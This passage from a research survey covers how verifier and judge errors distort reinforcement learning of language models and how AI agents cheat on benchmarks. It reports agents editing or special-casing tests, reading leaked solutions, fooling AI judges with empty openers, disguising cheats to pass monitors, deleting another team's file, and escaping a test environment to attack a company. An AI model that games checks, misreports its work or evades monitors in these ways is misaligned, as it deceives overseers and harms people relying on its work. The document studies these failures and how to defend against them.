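A model can easily satisfy a wrong key of this kind because the key contains mistakes the model already tends to make. Average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong key than with the correct one. Unlike the random reversals, the wrong key also rewarded the same mistake every time a question came up.

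Ordinary human mistakes in training data did similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset of questions to translate into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original version than on the corrected one.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tested how systematic errors in verdicts affect training by having models add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can check such sums exactly, so the researchers could introduce one error at a time into the verdicts and still measure true accuracy. They trained two models for 500 steps, then tested them on 500 new sums. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% right and OLMo3-7B got 16.2%.

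| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Fails a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Fails correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
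| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Systematic false negatives usually only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen soon learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo fooled the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

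False positives were worse. When near misses were marked as correct, almost every attempt was passing by about training step 50. The marks no longer differed between attempts, so the models had nothing more to learn from and their accuracy stopped improving.

The two trigger words led to different habits. On the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, the model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and did the arithmetic correctly. The model rewarded for "python" wrote a short program, made up the program's output and answered −33.0534. Early in training, an ordinary attempt was correct about one time in five, while an attempt containing "python" always passed. Training therefore reinforced the habit of writing code, even when the answers were wrong.

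The plateaus may also overstate what the models learned. Qwen already scored 53.3% before any training when the team made its word choice less random, so 64.3% is a smaller improvement than it seems.

### Predicting the damage

Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage to explain why some triggers are worse than others. They calculate each attempt's advantage using correct verdicts, then average the advantages of the attempts that contain the trigger. Suppose three attempts in the group of eight above contain a trigger phrase, and two of those three are correct. The phrase's conditional advantage is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58) / 3 = 0.96. If all three were wrong, it would be −0.58.

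The team then trained a separate model for each of 51 short phrases, with a verifier that passed any answer containing the phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Attempts containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
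| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Training reached a plateau when the model was rewarded for a phrase that tended to accompany correct answers. If the phrase tended to accompany wrong answers, training collapsed when the phrase was common at the start, but a rare phrase usually faded away. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the sum.

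The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. "To the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common at the start, but one model reached 68% and the other 2%. In another experiment, the team let fewer near misses pass by having the verifier accept only those on one side of the correct answer. It made fewer mistakes at first but led to worse results, probably because it taught the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

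The same error was harmless to another model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python" during training and learned normally. The original models also stopped exploiting the error when "python" produced a false pass only half the time.

Conditional advantage is hard to use because a developer needs correct verdicts to calculate it and has to guess which features of an answer might be triggers. The planted errors were also cruder than most natural ones, though the team saw the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model. Gupta and Joshi found less harm from ordinary programming tests that checked too little. These tests raised training rewards by about 8 points but didn't affect accuracy on held-out tests, and false positives didn't grow over 800 steps. Flawed tests are most dangerous when the model can find a repeatable way to exploit them.

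### Judges that pass empty answers

Models have also found such exploits in AI judges that nobody planted. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a model that learned to answer with only short openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept passing these answers even though they contained no solution. By the end, 94% of the model's answers were just "Thought Process:", according to Gupta and Joshi. Some judges could also pass an answer that was only a colon.

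Chance affects whether a model finds the exploit. In another experiment in the survey, researchers ran the same maths training ten times with different random starting conditions. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and this behaviour became established within about 170 steps. A developer who had done only one training run with the judge could easily have missed the problem.

Exploitation can be less obvious when the judge uses a rubric. Early in training on medical answers, a weak judge was wrong about 39% of the criteria it newly credited the model with meeting, and this share later rose to 65%. The share didn't rise with a stronger judge, but a stronger judge can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. When other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

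### How much a better judge helps

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye replaced the tests in their Python experiment with judges that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model's score peaked at 87.1%, close to the 90.0% it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges passed over 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the smaller one's passes were wrong. This suggests that false positives caused the lower scores, though the team ran the experiment only once with each judge and didn't test the judges on the same answers.

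There is no clear level of accuracy at which a judge becomes safe to use. Lv and colleagues trained models on open-ended questions with three reward models, judges that output a score instead of a written verdict. The one with 75% accuracy worked almost as well as the one with 85%, but the one with 65% was clearly worse. In another study, cited by Gupta and Joshi, judges with up to 81% accuracy made a model worse than before training, and judges with at least 92% improved it.

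*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on medical, legal and financial questions. It scored each judge by its agreement with three leading models, using F1, where 1 is perfect. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both scored about 0.76. Training Qwen3 8B with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best results, but training it on its own verdicts left it worse than before. A model that judges itself may reward its own mistakes, as the wrong answer key did, though the study doesn't identify the cause.

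Gemma was also cheap, at $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the reference judges. On average, models trained with Gemma came within 1 point of those trained with the best judge. However, the team chose Gemma for this comparison after seeing the results. It also didn't train any models with the reference judges, so the results don't show whether those judges would have produced better models.

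The reference judges, which also scored the trained models, may share blind spots with the cheaper judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models trained against a reasoning judge learned to fool the reference judge as well. The models' answers reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark.

### Remedies and the errors they address

A developer who knows *a* and *b* can correct each mark by subtracting *a* and dividing by *J*. If *a* is 10% and *b* is 15%, a pass becomes 1.2 and a fail becomes −0.13. Good attempts then average 1 and bad attempts average 0, as they would with perfect verdicts. GRPO would cancel this correction when it rescales the group's marks, so the developer has to apply it afterwards. The correction restores the strength of the learning signal, but a false pass still gets the same mark as a real one.

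Zhu and Kang gave one such method the true error rates for an answer key that was half wrong. It did no better than ordinary GRPO, and the other improved algorithms they tried did no better either. All were more than 3 points below training on correct answers. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers have usually tested each remedy on only one kind of error:

| Remedy | Errors studied | Result | Weakness |
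|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for known error rates | Random errors, and good answers rejected for their format | 1.2 to 2.8 points better than a rule-based check on real errors | Fails on wrong keys that match the model's own mistakes |
| Have a small model recheck rejected answers | Good answers rejected by rigid rules | 2.6 to 2.8 points better, for 6% more time per step | May add false positives |
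| Use a verifier that outputs a score instead of writing a verdict | Simple patterns that fool judges | Resisted exploitation in training | Can be strict: one rejected 39% of correct answers |
| Retrain the judge on known triggers | Empty and formulaic answers | Prevented all eight collapses | New triggers still worked 9% to 31% of the time |
| Correct the answer key | Wrong answers | Recovered the lost accuracy | Takes skilled labour |
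| Alternate with an exact verifier | Planted plateaus and collapses | Prevented both, if used often enough | Needs an exact verifier |

Egashira and colleagues tested the last remedy. When they used the exact verifier on every tenth step, most of the runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. The models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Since all their answers then passed the faulty verifier, the models learned only on the steps that used the exact one.

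A judge that was reliable at the start of training may also need replacing later. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without an answer key that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. They recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a more trustworthy score alongside the reward. If the reward rises while the trusted score stays flat or falls, the model may be exploiting the judge.

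### From short answers to long tasks

Most of this evidence comes from short answers to mathematics and coding problems. Of the 46 training studies in the survey, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained models with more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi searched for work published up to September 2026 and found no training experiments on verifier errors in multi-step agent tasks. The closest evidence comes from Cursor, whose coding agent learned to issue broken commands and ask unnecessary questions to avoid bad rewards. Cursor fixed both flaws, so we don't know how much damage they would have done.

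Wrong verdicts could do more harm in long tasks. A single false pass reinforces every action in an attempt, which may include hundreds of bad ones. Success is also rarer on difficult work, so a larger share of passes are false. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time and the test has the same error rates as before (*a* = 10%, *b* = 15%), 69% of the passes are false. Random errors like these would still average out over many attempts, but each attempt may take hours. On the other hand, a trigger word that gets a short answer past a judge is less likely to work on a test that compares a whole database.

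Researchers could find out by adapting the ETH Zurich experiment to customer-service tasks that have an exact database test. They could plant an error that passes any agent claiming to have finished, then track true success during training. Successful agents usually claim success too, so the claim probably has a positive conditional advantage. On the arithmetic tasks, triggers of that kind led to a plateau rather than a collapse.

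## Agents that satisfy the evaluator instead of the task

The ETH Zurich researchers planted errors in their verifiers, but agents also exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies the evaluator but violates the intent of the task. Some see each case as a fixable flaw in one evaluator. Others expect the problem to grow, because more capable agents are also better at finding flaws.

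### Finding the answer and fooling the grader

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, divides cheating into two kinds (Hamin and Edelman, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*). In solution contamination, the agent gets information that reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough of a security exercise. In grader gaming, the agent exploits a gap in the scoring, for example by disabling a check that its code is supposed to pass.

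An agent that looks up the answer has usually produced correct work, though its score overstates its skill, while an agent that fools the grader may have produced nothing useful. Looking something up is cheating only in some settings. A programmer who checks whether a newer version of the software already fixes a bug is working sensibly, but an agent that does so on SWE-bench Verified defeats the purpose of the test.

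CAISI searched its own past evaluations and found little cheating. On Cybench, a set of security exercises, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded by looking up the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, 0.1% succeeded by looking up the answer and 0.2% by gaming the grader. The highest rate, 4.8%, was on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where some agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the vulnerability named in the task.

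*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a later study of security tasks, found much more cheating. It audited every trajectory from 22 models on 23 tasks each. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of attempts on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheated passes therefore made up about 15% of attempts and 37.1% of passes. The models and settings differed from CAISI's, and CAISI's figures are lower bounds, so the two studies don't show how much cheating has increased.

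### Audits of public benchmarks

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, an AI agent that looks for ways to cheat on a benchmark before anyone else does. It reads the grading code, lists the flaws, and tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. It is allowed to take only actions an agent could take during a normal evaluation.

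BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. On nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and WebArena, it got a near-perfect score without solving a single task. The flaws were of eight kinds:

| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent can alter the environment in which the grader runs |
| Answers within reach | The agent can get at the reference solution |
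| Running untrusted material | The grader executes something the agent supplied |
| Judge manipulation | Text in the agent's work acts as an instruction to a model judge |
| Loose matching | The grader accepts an answer for containing the right words |
| Gaps in logic | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Trusting untrusted reports | The grader relies on results the agent could have changed |
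| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require |

Most of the flaws affected either one task or a whole benchmark. The few that affected a whole benchmark caused most of the damage, so the number of flaws in a benchmark doesn't reliably show how easy it is to cheat on.

BenchJack could read the grading code. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three leading models knew only the instructions. They tried to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks and succeeded on 409 (22%). Many tasks may therefore be safe only while agents don't know how the grader works. The researchers had told the models to look for shortcuts, so neither audit shows how often agents cheat unprompted.

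Some published scores have included answers that agents got by cheating. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues report that it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' history. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%.

DebugML, a group at the University of Pennsylvania, has looked for cheating in leaderboard submissions. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues argue that auditors should compare trajectories, because a judge that reads them one at a time misses some patterns. For example, an odd answer may look like a lucky guess in one trajectory, but it is more suspicious if the same agent gives it forty times.

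DebugML also supplied most of the trials in Harbor's *rewardhackbench*, a set of 1,000 labelled attempts at Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. In 469 of them, the cheating was in the harness, and in another 373, the agent itself exploited the task. The people who submit an agent can therefore be responsible for cheating, as well as the model. Because the set is meant for testing judges, these counts do not estimate how common cheating is.

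Terminal-Bench now scores an attempt 0 if the agent finds a loophole, such as a solution on the internet. If the submitters alter the benchmark or give their agent task-specific information, the maintainers remove the whole submission. One company had hidden encrypted solutions inside its agent. Submitters must now provide a trajectory for every passing attempt. An AI judge checks them all, and submitters can challenge its findings.

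### Measuring how often agents cheat

*ImpossibleBench* measures cheating with tasks that an agent can't pass honestly. It changes the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might call for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to reject 7. The agent can see the tests but is told not to alter them and to stop if they are wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

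GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks with one altered test result, but only 2.9% of the time on similarly altered short programming problems. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and treated it differently. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated openly in one case, correcting a faulty test against instructions and then saying so in its final summary.

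*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) instead leaves a shortcut in tasks that agents can also solve honestly. For 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, the researchers put the reference solution and the tests in a folder the agent could open, as if left there by accident. Software recorded every access, so no judge had to interpret what the agent did. The table shows how often each model used the folder under five sets of instructions.

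| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Warned of a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

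Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, because a developer can forbid cheating in general but can't name a flaw that nobody has found yet. That general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate rose, but the increase was small enough that it could be due to chance. Even under an explicit ban on reading the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 ran the files and then reasoned that this might be allowed.

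The figures are lower bounds in one respect, since the software detects only the planted shortcut. But without a warning, opening the folder isn't always dishonest, because a note inside describes the contents and doesn't forbid reading them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) measures whether a shortcut inflates an agent's results. It adds a misleading pattern to the public data of a machine-learning task but not to the held-out data, so an agent that relies on the pattern does much better on the public data.

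The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, covers a wider range of conduct. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 private scenarios. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. For example, one agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was using.

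| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be due to chance.

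Cheating rates depend on the setting as well as the model. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs on Gray Swan's scenarios and 17.4% on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench with the general warning. Roth and colleagues also ran it on two other coding benchmarks, and it cheated at least 78% of the time on ImpossibleBench and at most 2% on EvilGenie. The ranking of models also depends on the benchmark. Of the four models they compared this way, GLM-5.2 cheated most on their own benchmark and least on ImpossibleBench.

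### Can repairs keep up?

Wang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that flawed benchmarks can be repaired. They had a second agent fix the flaws that BenchJack found, then ran BenchJack again. The old exploits almost stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones, and the first repairs more than halved the share of hackable tasks on only four benchmarks. Repeating the process on those four brought the share below 10% within three rounds, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. A stronger attacker than BenchJack might still find exploits in those two.

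Repairs failed mainly where the benchmark's basic design was unsafe, for instance because the agent and the grader ran in the same process. Such flaws can still be fixed in principle, but that means rebuilding the benchmark rather than changing a few lines of code.

There is also evidence that the problem gets worse as models become more capable. On ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero (2026) argues in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, and NIST warns that they may become better at finding new ways to cheat. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test escaped their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face,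 mainly to learn how to deceive the test's scorer.

Gray Swan's figures count against the simplest version of this argument, that more capable models cheat more often. The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the strongest public models. Anthropic's rate also fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. But a developer's models could cheat less often while getting better at cheating, and the remaining cases would then be harder to catch.

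Roth and colleagues found that agents used the planted shortcut more often on harder tasks. Better models may therefore cheat less on today's benchmarks because they can solve them honestly, then cheat more when people give them harder work. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that it still misses some as its training tasks become more complex and its models more capable.

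### Better aims or better recognition of tests

A model may also have a low rate because it recognises that it is being tested. Keeping the scenarios private, as Gray Swan does, stops a model from memorising them, but it could still recognise that a scenario looks artificial.

Two studies tested whether models cheat more when tests are more realistic, as would be expected if they behave well mainly when a scenario looks like a test. Neither found that they did. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an AI auditor real system prompts, tools and code to build its scenarios with. When the scenarios' transcripts were compared with real ones, the share that passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), adding a codebase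 reduced reward hacking, possibly because models treat rougher solutions as acceptable for toy problems.

This is moderate evidence against the idea that recognition explains the low rates. It isn't conclusive, because even the improved scenarios were usually distinguishable from real use, and the newest models may be better at detecting the difference.

A revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that not observing failures doesn't prove that the model is reliable in other settings. The card also has a section on cases where the model reasons about how people will grade it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions whether OpenAI could have corrected serious reward hacking so quickly, since it released Astra less than two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July incident. The timing is a reason to want better evidence, but it doesn't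 show on its own that the improvement isn't real.

A more direct test would be to plant harmless, monitored shortcuts in a random sample of real jobs, with the customers' consent, and compare how often agents cheat there with how often they cheat on benchmarks. If the rates matched, agents recognizing that they were being tested would be unlikely to explain the benchmark rate.

### When cheating spreads to other conduct

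Reward hacking in training might also change how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in November 2025. They taught a model ways to cheat, partly by training it on synthetic documents, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training.

The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour got worse on all six of the team's tests of other misconduct. Among other things, it cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code. The decline began at about the point when successful cheating passed 2% of attempts. For comparison, the team also ran training on the same tasks with cheating discouraged.

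Ordinary safety training on chat conversations improved the model's behaviour in chat, but some of the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also helped. It still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer spread to other misconduct, probably because the model had not learned to associate cheating with breaking rules.

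The experiment shows that cheating can spread this way, but not how often it does in ordinary training, because the team first taught the model how to cheat. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom followed up the work and found some of the same effect outside Anthropic's training environments (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). Anthropic has since paused its riskiest reinforcement learning, according to *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*.

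A rule against cheating is useful during an evaluation, but if the same rule is used in training while the verifier still rewards cheating, the model may learn that breaking rules is rewarded.

### Defences and what they cost

Isolating the agent prevents many kinds of cheating, but it can remove tools the agent would have in real use. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says the centre now runs coding evaluations offline. For security tasks, CAISI lets agents install software and visit approved websites, because they often used the internet for legitimate reasons such as reading documentation. CAISI also found that it had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, which made their scores harder to compare.

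Hiding the tests reduced cheating on ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks almost to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks because agents could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored those scores. This stopped agents from editing the tests, but not from writing code that recognised them. CAISI suggests adding hidden tests with different values, which such code would probably fail.

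Rules in the prompt are easy to add, but their effect varies. A stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on ImpossibleBench's short problems, but only from 66% to 54% on its larger ones. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest rules reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more when given rules, and others switched from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

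Rules can also forbid too much. CAISI had told agents not to look up any additional information about a software vulnerability, which stopped them from reading the program's source code, something a human researcher would do. It now lets agents read the code and forbids only looking up analyses and ready-made attacks.

On ImpossibleBench, letting agents flag a faulty task for a person and stop reduced cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Scores on the original tasks fell only slightly. At least for the OpenAI models, much of the cheating seems to have depended on having to keep trying.

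### Catching rare cheating afterwards

The remaining defence is to read trajectories after the work is done, and reading many of them requires AI models. On ImpossibleBench, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on larger ones. Some agents avoided detection by giving a plausible excuse. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to stop a program from favouring an outdated setting, but made it favour that setting to pass the test. It described the change as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

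Newer monitors have done better on METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which contains agent trajectories labeled by human reviewers. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested five models as monitors on this dataset, including GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. With false alarms allowed on 5% of clean trajectories, the best monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98%.

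Part of the difference from ImpossibleBench may come from the labels. In METR's data, a hack counts only if a human reviewer recognised it, so any hack the reviewer missed would be labelled clean. In ImpossibleBench, every pass is known to be a cheat, including those a person would miss. The 98% may therefore be too high for well-disguised cheating.

Even a monitor that catches 98% of cheating can produce mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. Suppose it reads 100,000 trajectories and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones:

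| Share that involve cheating | Cheats caught | Cheats missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 200 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 1% | 980 | 20 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 2 | 4,995 | 2% |

OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, a monitor would produce that ratio if about 3.3% of trajectories involved cheating. If 1% did, the monitor would have to flag only about 1% of clean trajectories, instead of 5%, for half its alarms to be real.

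The monitor would still save a great deal of work. If 1% of trajectories involved cheating, people would have to read 5,930 flagged trajectories instead of all 100,000 and would miss only 20 cheats. At ten minutes each, that would take about 990 hours instead of 16,700. Whether that much review is worthwhile depends on the damage a missed cheat could do. But automatically failing every flagged attempt would be a mistake, since five in six would not involve cheating.

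A second monitor could check the first one's alarms. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would confirm 960 of the 980 real cheats and only about 250 of the false alarms, so about 80% of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice, some trajectories would probably mislead both models, as Kohli found with panels of judges. CAISI combines several reviewing models and also gives them the intended solution, which made them better at recognising shortcuts.

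Hall and Thompson conclude that AI monitors are unsuited to catching nearly every case of misconduct but extremely useful for estimating how common it is. When misconduct is rare, however, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can distort that estimate. If the true rate is 1% and the monitor flags 5% of clean trajectories, it flags 5.93% of all trajectories, and the usual correction recovers the 1%. But if the monitor actually flags 4.5% of clean trajectories and the analyst still assumes 5%, the corrected estimate is 0.47%, less than half the true rate. Estimating rare misconduct therefore requires a very precise false-alarm rate, measured on trajectories like the ones under review.

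Reading very long trajectories can also be expensive. METR spent about $400,000 on AI analysis for its investigation of the July incident, which involved about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long. It warned that its analysis agents may have made errors it didn't catch, and that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In Hall and Thompson's study, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the trajectories.

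## Outcomes that arrive late

It can take a long time to find out whether an agent succeeded, for two reasons. The task may be long, so nobody can judge the result until the agent has taken hundreds of steps. Or the agent may finish quickly but the consequences appear later, as when a bug surfaces months after a merge or a customer doesn't renew. Some developers would rather wait for the result that matters, while others would act on an earlier substitute measure, because a result that takes a year can't inform decisions made before then.

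### Tasks that take days

Kinniment and colleagues report time horizons of up to 27 hours of human working time on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27 hours could be as low as about 12 or as high as about 62. The speed of progress is more certain, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

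Someone can at least check the answers to those tasks at the end. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, but recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. On another open-ended research task, METR (2026) saw Claude Mythos 5 choose poorly which measures of success to focus on. That is a serious weakness in long work without a test, where the agent has to set its own intermediate targets.

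### One verdict for hundreds of steps

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took ten steps or a thousand. GRPO, the training method described earlier, gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose an agent that normally succeeds half the time damages a database at step 60, which cuts its chance of success to 10%. It repairs most of the damage at step 90, which raises the chance to 45%, and then fails for an unrelated reason. Training discourages the repair as much as the damage. If the attempt had succeeded, training would have reinforced both.

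Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is called credit assignment. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) attributes part of GRPO's difficulty to its baseline. GRPO compares each result with the average from the start of the task, even for steps the agent took after its prospects had changed. Over enough attempts, good steps still appear more often in successes than in failures, but the signal for each step gets weaker as tasks get longer. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, says this is why credit assignment has become the central technical problem in training them.

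### Giving each step its own score

One remedy is to estimate the agent's chance of success before and after each step. *GraphHCA* (2026) bases a step's credit on the change in the logarithm of that chance. A step that raises the chance from 40% to 60% gets ln(60/40), or +0.41, and one that lowers it from 60% to 15% gets −1.39. Developers can train a second model, called a critic, to predict these chances, but this takes a lot of computing power for large language models and is especially hard when successes are rare.

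They can also restart the agent from the same point several times and count how often it succeeds. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes a method that uses such reruns to train a process reward model, which scores individual steps. Scores based on only a few reruns are noisy. If a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, eight reruns from before the step and eight from after it will make the step look harmful about a quarter of the time. More reruns would reduce the noise, but each rerun of a day-long task can take hours.

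Other methods score individual steps using existing attempts. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent summarises its progress as it works and cites the turns it considers critical. The training program compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts at the same task, then adjusts how much credit those turns get. This method outperformed the strongest competing methods on difficult search and research tasks. However, a decisive turn gets no extra credit if the agent never recognises it as important.

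*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) uses the environment's immediate response to each action, along with a record of repeated failures. This feedback is easy to collect, but it can mislead. For example, a test written to reproduce a bug should fail at first, so an error message can result from a good step. Designers can instead add intermediate checks, such as whether the data loaded correctly before the analysis began. These checks are reliable for the steps they cover, but they can penalise an agent that reaches the goal by another route.

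Because step scores are noisy, some methods mix them with the verdict on the whole attempt. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, point out that what happens after a step also depends on later actions and on the environment. They reduce the step's score according to

weight = variation due to the chosen action / total variation.

If the action accounts for a quarter of the variation in results, the step score keeps a quarter of its strength. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives step scores more weight in the mixture when the agent was less sure of its response. The step score for a confident mistake would therefore count for less.

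Both mixing methods improved results on simulated household chores and online shopping, and the first also improved them on simulated science experiments. These tasks are far shorter than a job that takes a person 27 hours, so the results are only weak evidence about such jobs. Most of the methods also only redistribute the final verdict among the steps, so they don't work properly if that verdict is wrong or hasn't arrived yet.

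### Verdicts on an old version

A developer may replace an agent before its delayed outcomes are known. Cursor can produce a new version of its coding agent about every five hours. If it waited 14 days to see which edits users reversed, it could produce about 67 newer versions in the meantime, and the results would describe how the old version behaved.

A standard correction weights each old attempt by the probability that the new version would take the same actions, divided by the probability that the old version would. This works for small changes and short attempts. In a 200-step attempt, if the new version is 2% more likely to take each action, the weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. If it is 2% less likely, the weight is about 0.02. A few old attempts can then dominate the result. Developers can cap the weights, which reduces noise but introduces bias.

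### What a short window misses

A short observation window makes work look more durable than it is. If projects eventually reverse 30% of an agent's changes, and half of those reversals happen within 14 days, a 14-day window shows a reversal rate of 15%.

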